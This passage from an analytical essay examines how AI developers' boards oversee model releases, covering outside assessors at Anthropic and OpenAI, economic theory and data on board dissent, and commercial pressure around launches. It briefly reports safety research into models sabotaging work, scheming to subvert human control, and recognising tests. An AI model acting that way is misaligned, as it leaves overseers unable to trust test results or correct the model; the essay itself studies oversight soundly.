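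### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Outside reviewers can supply some of that expertise. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and published its assessment in October 2025. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

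METR came close to independently reviewing a safety case. It examined Anthropic's reasoning as well as the test results, read a fuller version of the report than Anthropic released, and published its disagreements under its own name. Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version.

METR published its review about five months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, too late to affect the release. Anthropic had launched newer models by then. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model, but nobody could have undone any harm it had already caused. The timing was sensible for a trial of the method, since both sides could learn without delaying a product. But the trial did not test whether Anthropic would wait for an outsider's opinion or change its mind because of one.

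METR's agreement to review the report and the report's publication did not give Anthropic's directors a decision to make. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can replace directors, can now request an outside review, which could give them a critical opinion. The review would be more useful if the trustees requested it early enough to receive it before the executives decided.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

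OpenAI had used outside evaluators for years before it invited any to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. When METR evaluated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards and access to the unedited chain of thought. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, according to METR (2026).

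The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further, but the investigators had little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this point comes from the investigators' own report.

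On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Later that month OpenAI published principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these, a developer should have time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose assignments differ a good deal.

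**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will check whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Eight days earlier, Apollo Research had argued that every safety case must make four claims about scheming, and that evaluators need deep and persistent access to verify them.

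Apollo can see relevant code, training data and results, and can query intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, creates a security risk or contains intellectual property, but may not withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

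Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, a large number of transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

**Goodfire** studies the inner workings of AI models. It will monitor training runs and help debug them, and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a board looking for an independent opinion should give it less weight than the other three firms' work.

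### Access to staff, and what the assessors may publish

Most of the early criticism was that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for testing safety claims. The company also said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

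The restrictions on conversations could matter more than the missing Slack access. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has good reasons to control who discusses trade secrets with visitors, but the rules mean that an employee who thinks a safety case is misleading can't tell Apollo privately. After the October dismissals, few would want to do so openly.

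It is also hard for Apollo to publish what it learns from employees, because it needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because readers can at least tell which results are incomplete. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

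Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI's employees use, which are the models the public otherwise has the least evidence about.

For board oversight, Transluce's terms make up for much of this by promising the SSC the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also bring disputes about access to the committee's attention, directly if necessary. The directors could therefore learn about a problem in an internal model without relying on an executive to pass it on, even if Transluce cannot mention it in public. No similar promise is publicly known in OpenAI's agreements with the other three, though the committee could ask for their findings under its power to demand information.

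By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about how much Apollo could see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused.

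Both men could be describing the same access. A very large training run can provide plenty of data but little about internal use or later tests, which would leave three of Apollo's four questions mostly unanswered. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it entered the arrangement knowing it was a compromise.

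### Whether the findings arrive in time

The table compares the remedies by what they could do for a board. The internal audit row describes Schuett's proposal, and the other rows describe actual arrangements.

| Check | Access | Who may redact | Do the findings reach the board? | Before the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company records and staff | Nobody, for the board's copy | Yes, directly | Only if the board asks for it |
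| METR's review of Anthropic's report (2025) | A fuller text than the public version | Anthropic, for its own public report | No public commitment known | No, about five months after release |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI may request it | No public commitment known | Not tied to a decision |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | OpenAI | No public commitment known | Not tied to a decision |
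| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI may request it | Yes, unredacted, to the SSC | Not tied to a decision |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | OpenAI | No public commitment known | Findings go to researchers as work continues |

A late report is a bigger problem for a board than a redacted one, because the board can read material that the public can't. Redaction has still received more attention than timing. None of the November agreements is known to require OpenAI to delay a training run or a release until an assessor has finished. Apollo's work lasts four months, but in 2026 OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model.

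Making every release wait four months for an outside report would be expensive, and some of the evidence would be out of date by the end. Permanent assessors could avoid much of this delay because they would already know the systems when a new model arrived. The SSC could then get their opinion on a safety case within days. It can already delay a release until OpenAI deals with its concerns, which could include the lack of an assessor's opinion.

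thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR look at how models behave, and Transluce looks at the quality of the tests. In the India episode, Microsoft skipped a required review. The model was not especially dangerous, and nobody has shown that a test was faulty. Finding skipped reviews is ordinary work for an internal auditor.

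Transluce's work is the most relevant to the problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because directors could use it to judge how far to trust a passing result. OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees and decides whether to grant requests for more, so the company still partly controls the evidence. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The two also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. An outsider could then compare the test results with what the people deciding on a release heard about them.

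## Why boards seldom refuse what executives propose

Even a board that receives honest evidence in good time may approve nearly everything. In confidential minutes from 11 Israeli companies, directors turned down all or part of the chief executive's proposal in about one decision in 40. The number of refusals alone can't show whether directors accept whatever reaches them or executives propose only what they expect directors to accept.

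### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The paper's theory applies to any superior who relies on a subordinate's knowledge, and its first example is a board and management.

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI model and could release it to everyone, only to vetted customers, or under one of several other plans. At first, neither the board nor the executives can tell the options apart, though some would turn out very badly. The executives investigate, and with probability e they learn how good each option is. Otherwise they learn nothing. The board investigates separately and succeeds with probability E. For both, each further increase in the chance of success takes more effort than the last. The board and the executives prefer the same option with probability a.

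The board has formal authority, so it can always overrule the executives. There are three possible outcomes:

- **The board is informed**, with probability E. It chooses the option it prefers.
- **Only the executives are informed**, with probability (1 − E) × e. They recommend the option they prefer, and the board accepts it.
- **Nobody is informed**, with probability (1 − E) × (1 − e). Nothing goes ahead.

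An uninformed board accepts the executives' recommendation because its alternatives are to pick blindly or do nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume that the executives' choice is also the board's favourite with probability a, and that it otherwise does the board no harm.

Take a board that is rarely informed, with E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and a = 0.8. The share of decisions that the executives settle is:

(1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81

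The two sides disagree in a fifth of these:

0.81 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.162

So the executives settle 81% of decisions, and in 16% of all decisions the board accepts an option it would not have chosen if informed. The board overrules the executives only when both sides are informed and they disagree, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8% of decisions, so an outsider would see almost no conflict. For every refusal, there are nine decisions in which the board would have chosen differently if it had known more.

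If the board works harder and raises E to 0.5, the executives settle 45% of decisions, and the board accepts an option it would not have chosen in 9%. That assumes the executives investigate as thoroughly as before, but in the theory they don't. An informed board follows its own preference whatever the executives have found, so their work affects the outcome only when the board is uninformed. They keep investigating until the extra effort costs them as much as it brings in:

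(1 − E) × b = the cost to the executives of a little more investigation

Here b is the value to the executives of getting their preferred option. When E rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the left side falls from 0.9b to 0.5b, and the executives do less. How much less depends on how their costs rise. For example, if the cost is proportional to the square of e, e falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

| Share of all decisions | E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | E = 0.5, e = 0.9 | E = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
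|---|---|---|---|
| Executives settle the matter | 81% | 45% | 25% |
| Board accepts an option it would not have chosen | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Board overrules the executives | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Nobody is informed and nothing goes ahead | 9% | 5% | 25% |
| Board gets the option it prefers | 75% | 86% | 70% |

In the last column, the board puts in more effort but gets its preferred option less often than when it barely investigated. If the executives' costs rose more steeply, e would fall less and the scrutiny could still be worthwhile.

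### How far the theory fits a safety decision

Scrutiny discourages initiative in some of a safety committee's work but not all of it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Checking whether staff completed a required review is similar, so directors needn't worry that it will sap initiative. Deciding between a limited release and a three-month delay is closer to the situation their theory describes.

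The assumption that the executives' choice never harms the board is harder to accept for AI. Suppose the board gains 1 from accepting its preferred option and loses L from accepting a wrong one. If the executives recommend the board's preferred option with probability a = 0.8, an uninformed board gains on average from accepting only if 0.8 is more than 0.2 × L, so L must be less than 4. A board that doesn't understand the evidence should refuse if the harm from a bad release would be more than four times the benefit of a good one.

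Aghion and Tirole consider a similar situation in a footnote. If the executives can prove what they know, an uninformed board can still use its authority by withholding approval until they produce evidence that rules out the harmful option. A safety case has much the same purpose, although the executives' control over testing limits how much the evidence proves.

The executives may also prefer to keep the board uninformed. In the first example, if the board learns nothing, they get their preferred option 90% of the time, because that is how often they are informed. If the board is informed, they get it only 80% of the time, which is how often the two sides agree. Aghion and Tirole conclude that subordinates whose aims differ enough from their superior's will withhold information that would help the superior investigate.

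### What researchers have measured

Researchers rarely see how directors vote. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained the complete minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at 11 companies, each wholly or about half owned by the Israeli government. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified 2,459 items, recording whether the directors voted with the chief executive, asked for more information or changed the proposal.

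The directors voted against the chief executive in 0.9% of decisions and partly against in about another 1.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive, but the text uses that figure for non-unanimous votes.) On business matters, the directors disagreed 1% of the time. Management presented them with a single option 99% of the time. One chief executive chose a major strategic partner himself and then told the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

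These boards were more active than their votes suggest. They asked for further information on 8% of items and changed the proposal or took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, with some overlap. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive.

The largest counts come from China, where regulators have since 2004 required listed companies to publish dissent by independent directors (those without material business ties to the company). *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and counts 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Only 5.9% of independent directors ever did so, usually alone, and their dissent rarely stopped the proposal. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors’ Monitoring* (Ding,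 Lin and colleagues, 2022), which uses data up to 2019, reports an even lower rate of dissent per proposal.

| Study | Sample | Rate of dissent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | 11 Israeli companies, one year each, 2007–2009 | 2.5% of decisions at least partly against the chief executive | Few companies, government-appointed directors, no record of private conversations |
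| Jiang and colleagues | Listed Chinese companies, 2004–2012 | About 0.6% of board meetings | Estimated number of meetings, public votes |
| Ding and colleagues | 3,728 listed Chinese companies, 2004–2019 | 0.27% of 878,193 proposals | Public votes, one country |

The Chinese rates are probably low partly because the votes are public. Jiang and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the time of a dissent and that banks became less willing to lend, so a director with a modest objection has good reason to settle it privately. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, expect companies to work harder to resolve disagreements when they would otherwise have to publish them, and they conjecture that dissent is more common in other countries. They also report that Chinese directors who dissent usually give mild, subjective reasons and rarely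 criticise management openly.

None of these researchers studied decisions about catastrophic risk. More than three-quarters of the Chinese dissents concerned investments and restructuring, deals with related parties, accounting and disclosure, or the choice of directors and officers. Directors of an AI developer might be more careful with a dangerous model than with a loan guarantee, or they might defer more to executives because they understand the model less.

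A frontier developer also makes too few major releases for a lack of refusals to prove much. Suppose a committee considered 12 launches, the number David Robinson worked on at OpenAI, and had a 2.5% chance of refusing each one, which is the Israeli rate. If the decisions were independent, the committee would have a 74% chance of refusing none. Even if it had a 10% chance of refusing each launch, it would still have a 28% chance of refusing none.

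### What happens before the vote

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion, but that those in the minority then frequently voted with the majority. At two of the companies, the board thought the annual budget needed large cuts. One board demanded a new budget. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said he saw the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence in him. Someone who saw only that board's vote would think the directors had liked the budget.

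This reluctance is partly social. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* cites research showing that corporate elites can punish a director for introducing conflict. Directors may also want to keep their jobs. Chinese independent directors may serve two three-year terms at a company, and management has considerable influence over who gets a second term. Jiang and colleagues found that directors in their first term were less likely to dissent than those in their second. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences in proposal quality could not affect the result. The journal version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* adds that directors dissent more after the chair who appointed them has left, or in the chair's last 60 days.

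The evidence is mixed on whether dissent hurts a director's career overall. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards, but *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?* reports that directors who spoke up lost more seats.

Anthropic's executives have less say over their directors' reappointment, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. The Chinese results probably apply more to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members rely on the leadership to renew their one-year terms.

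Directors also avoid choosing between experts. At one Israeli company, the board had to choose between two sets of assumptions, one from experts inside the firm and one from experts outside it, and the choice would greatly change the firm's financial reports. The directors refused for several months, told the experts to agree among themselves, and chose only when they had no alternative. An AI board might do the same if its safety staff and an outside assessor disagreed about whether a model had behaved deceptively, though this is conjecture. Asking for agreement is reasonable when it leads to another experiment, but less useful if the side that wants to release the model can wait for the other to give up.

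Late board papers and fixed launch dates leave directors less time to find their own objections. Aghion and Tirole observe, without giving data, that directors who don't get involved until the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report. They also show mathematically that a superior investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete, because each day of delay loses more than the investigation is likely to gain. Executives with a plan the board would dislike might therefore benefit from submitting it late, and a board that understood this would examine late proposals more closely.

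The argument about urgency works for ordinary products, where a mistake costs about as much as the sales lost to delay. But a competitor's launch next week doesn't reduce the harm from an unsafe AI model. A short deadline is therefore a poor reason to accept a doubtful safety case, though it is a good reason to decide quickly between two acceptable plans. It is unknown how often late papers or launch dates have influenced an AI developer's board.

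Executives may also sound out directors one at a time before a meeting. A chief executive who learns that one director has doubts could answer them, change the plan, or make sure the others are ready to outvote her. Minutes don't record these conversations, so their effect on safety decisions is conjecture too. But the Israeli study shows boards settling important matters outside meetings. Directors at one company agreed among themselves that the chief executive wasn't the right person and told him so several times. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

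### When a lack of refusals means the board is working

Sounding out directors before a vote can strengthen a board as well as weaken it, because executives who learn of an objection may deal with it before asking for approval. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting refusals must correct for this self-censorship. Jiang and colleagues say their statistics have a similar problem, because managers who want to avoid dissent are less likely to bring a dubious proposal to directors who would oppose it. The researchers do not measure how often this happens.

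In a small example from the Israeli minutes, two boards approved expensive early retirement plans, but only one made the executives justify the plan first. One chief executive gave a total cost without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave detailed costs, but the directors still wanted to know how the company would select the employees and whom it would hire to replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

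A board can deter executives only if they think it might notice a problem. To see this in Aghion and Tirole's theory, suppose also that the executives know which option an informed board would choose, and that a refusal harms them, perhaps through embarrassment. If they propose their own favourite anyway, the board accepts it with probability 1 − E and refuses it with probability E. When E is 0.1, the executives gain by trying unless the harm from a refusal is more than nine times the benefit of approval. When E is 0.5, they are deterred if the harm is greater than the benefit. A board with little information is therefore unlikely to deter executives unless a refusal would harm them severely.

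A well-informed board might therefore refuse less often than a poorly informed one. The board with E = 0.1 would refuse about 2% of proposals if executives always recommended what they wanted. The board with E = 0.5 might refuse none, because its executives no longer make proposals it might refuse.

However, some evidence suggests that executives don't remove every proposal that directors would object to. Ding and colleagues studied directors who had served alongside someone whom regulators later penalised for negligence. Although neither they nor anyone else at their companies had been penalised, these directors became about twice as likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted for years. If executives had already fixed everything objectionable, a greater fear of penalties would have produced few new objections. Some directors had probably been approving proposals that they doubted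 or hadn't examined closely. Kim and Oh (2017) found in Korean voting records that boards with more varied members were more likely to oppose and reject management's proposals. Executives who anticipated every objection would have adjusted their proposals to suit those boards too.

Both results are compatible with a lot of deterrence. A very small rate is still very small when doubled, and executives could have withdrawn many other proposals before anyone voted.

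### Records that would help to tell the difference

A developer could learn a lot from records it probably already keeps. The most useful records would start when executives first show a proposal to any director, because much of the bargaining may be over by the time the board meets.

| Record | What would suggest deterrence | What would suggest rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred decisions | Executives return with new tests or better safeguards | The same proposal returns and passes |
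| Conditions on approval | Directors impose limits that management had not planned | Management had already planned the limits |
| Drafts before and after questions | Staff change the evidence, safeguards or scope of release | Staff change only the wording |
| Withdrawn proposals | Executives' notes mention objections they expected from directors | Executives withdraw proposals only for commercial reasons |
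| Dates on which papers arrived | Directors had time to ask for more work | Papers came after the company had committed to a date |

Each of these signs can mislead on its own. Executives who know that directors like to impose conditions might ask for a wider release than they want, so that the board has something to cut. A deferral might only mean that the meeting ran late. The evidence would be more convincing if directors' questions regularly led to changes that delayed the company or lost it customers.

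A board's influence is hardest to detect when executives fix a proposal before any director sees it. The board's records would then show a sound safety case and a quick approval. Management's earlier drafts might show what changed and why. Changes in the board's membership could also help reveal its influence. For instance, if OpenAI's executives expected harder questions after Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee, later safety cases should contain stronger evidence or propose narrower releases, even if the committee refuses none of them. But OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules at the time, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to him.

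Companies are reluctant to publish such records because doing so would reveal product plans and might discourage directors from speaking freely. But researchers can learn from the records without companies publishing them. In the Israeli study, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read uncensored minutes under confidentiality agreements and published the totals without naming the companies. A frontier developer could give an outside researcher the same access to its safety committee's minutes, along with the drafts executives sent to the committee.

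## Market pressure on the decision

A board that holds back a model has to consider how the delay will harm the company, and competitors, investors, employees and customers can all increase that harm. Most of them have no vote on the safety case, but they can still influence the decision because the company depends on investors' money, employees' work and customers' business. OpenAI's directors faced this kind of pressure in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and agreed within five days to take him back.

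### What makes a delay expensive

AI models lose their commercial value quickly. Models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if a board delays a model that long, customers might already be able to get something similar for much less when it is released. The lost revenue would be smaller than the 80% figure suggests, because many customers would keep paying for an older model.

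Anthropic must also pay many of its bills regardless of what it releases. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, or about six years at the pace of the third quarter, when Zvi puts revenue at $16.8 billion. Growth makes the commitments affordable, and much of that growth comes from new models. But Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a delay of several months, though a smaller developer might not.

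Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms investing in young companies usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which can carry the right to block major decisions. A director who represents an investor can argue against a costly delay even if the funding terms include nothing about safety. OpenAI's board had no such director in November 2023, and Anthropic's preferred investors elected only one of seven directors before the company listed its shares.

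Employees have money at stake too. Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They presumably include some of the people who test models and write Risk Reports.

Pressure from large customers and partners is harder to assess. Two business customers, which many believe to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Their shares carry no votes, but Anthropic would struggle to replace their computing power. No public report shows any of these companies pressing Anthropic to release a model early. However, Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India before the two companies'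 joint safety board had approved it.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

A launch date can put pressure on a safety case before anyone has written it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developers' conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began, and had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Some employees thought the company had not properly followed its new process.

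OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o posed a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's rushed decision to release it may have been right. But by the time the results came in, a bad one would have meant cancelling a public event and leaving that week's publicity to Google. That gave staff a reason to interpret unclear results favourably, and a board that received only the final scores would not know how rushed the work had been. OpenAI has also held back a model despite an imminent event, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its own conference in 2026.

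### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. It used this power on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors. Fan and Nguyen describe what followed:

- **18 November:** Investors and employees were already pressing the board to bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who had resigned in protest.
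- **19 November:** The board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, who had held the post for two days.
- **20 November:** Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft, the letter claimed, had promised jobs for everyone.
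- **22 November:** Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

The letter kept gaining signatures after it appeared, and later press counts put the total above 700 out of about 770 employees. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, both of whom had supplied much of the board's evidence against Altman. Sutskever had also voted for the dismissal as a director.

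The directors gave way because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. No court or shareholder overturned the board's decision, and the board could have kept its legal control of OpenAI, but it could have lost nearly all the employees. Aghion and Tirole trace real authority to information, but the employees' power came from their ability to leave together. Better-informed directors would have faced the same threat, though they might have explained their decision well enough to avoid it.

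Money was probably part of the reason employees signed the letter. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. But many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation. In the letter, they criticized how the directors had handled the dismissal and called them incompetent to oversee the company. The signatures don't show how much each motive counted.

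The episode is weaker evidence about safety cases than people often assume, because the directors were removing a chief executive, not refusing a release, and had no safety case in front of them. Staff who revolt when a board removes a popular leader without explanation might accept a month's delay that leaves him in his job, if they could read the test results behind it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without a comparable revolt, but its own executives presented those pauses, and staff may accept a pause more easily from executives than from outside directors.

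The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show that directors need support from beyond the board to make a drastic decision last. OpenAI's directors could have gathered some of that support beforehand, for instance by preparing a fuller explanation for staff and talking to Microsoft. Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law might make it easier for a board to defend refusing to approve a safety case, but it would not stop employees from resigning.

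### Competition in the written rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability, unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this rule a binary trigger. Anthropic replaced it with its Risk Reports and a set of recommendations for the industry.

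The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if only the careful companies stop, less careful ones will build the most powerful models and the world may be no safer. The employee who led the rewrite added that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The employee also said the company had always reserved the right to drop commitments its rivals did not share.

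Critics dispute how clearly Anthropic communicated that last point. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in several years of conversations, no Anthropic employee had described the policy to him as conditional on other companies adopting something similar. They had told him only that Anthropic would revise it as it learned more. He argued that if the promise had been conditional from the start, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The employee who led the rewrite accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

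The change affects more than Anthropic's reputation. People may have joined the company, or accepted lighter regulation of it, because they believed it would stop. A director could also have cited the old rule to refuse a release. Now she would have to argue that the benefits of a pause outweighed the drawbacks in that case.

The new policy still allows a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on competitors, which version 3.4 keeps. Anthropic said in February that it would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company then delayed pretraining for six weeks in November without waiting for its rivals. Withdrawing the pledge gave its executives much more freedom to decide when to slow down.

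OpenAI kept its safeguard requirements but added an exception. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may lower them if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that such a release had happened. It reasons that the release would raise the danger for everyone, so its own safeguards would reduce the total risk by less.

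| | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of competition | The company may go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends to the industry | The company may lower its required safeguards in the affected area |
| Main conditions | Explain the risks and benefits, and compare safeguards with those of competitors if the case relies on them | Find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor |
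| Who must agree | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive, whose decision the board may reverse |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter as written, and it is not known to have used the exception. But the promise to stay more protective than a competitor could still permit a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI normally required safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor released a similar model whose safeguards stop 80%. Safeguards that stop 81% would meet this condition but let through 19 attempts in every 100 instead of one. The condition on overall risk should prevent this if OpenAI has far more users than the competitor, but that depends on an estimate made by OpenAI, which wants to release the model.

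Stelling and colleagues feared this kind of weakening. Anthropic's joint vote guards against it better than OpenAI's procedure, which depends on the directors noticing the adjustment and stepping in.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had sold shares to the public at $83 each. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most of any listing on record. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because a public benefit corporation must consider more than their returns. However, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and that the shares rose 17% on their first day. These figures don't show whether investors would have paid even more for an ordinary company.

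US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and Anthropic's filing devotes 93 pages to the subject. Several of its warnings bear directly on a board that must approve a model:

- Safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them.
- Anthropic regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and it may judge wrongly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports this warning.
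- New models could arrive faster than the company can evaluate and protect them.
- Models may recognise a test, which limits what Anthropic can learn from it.

A draft that Reuters saw earlier also described safety research as expensive, with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and salaries for limited funds. It gave no spending figure. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

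Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of what it plans to do. But they mean shareholders have been warned that safety may cost them money, which should make a later delay easier to justify. Zvi still thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as a message to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If directors believe that, they have a strong commercial reason to approve the models that speed up research, which are also among the hardest to make a safety case for.

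New shareholders have little direct power over the directors because the trust and the founders control board elections. The Standard reports that after most of the founders have left and their special stock is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of them each year. Employees also have special voting stock. Zvi explains that their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up part of their own financial interest.

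These arrangements protect directors from being voted out over a delay, but the company's share price could still fall, which would make future fundraising and recruitment more expensive.

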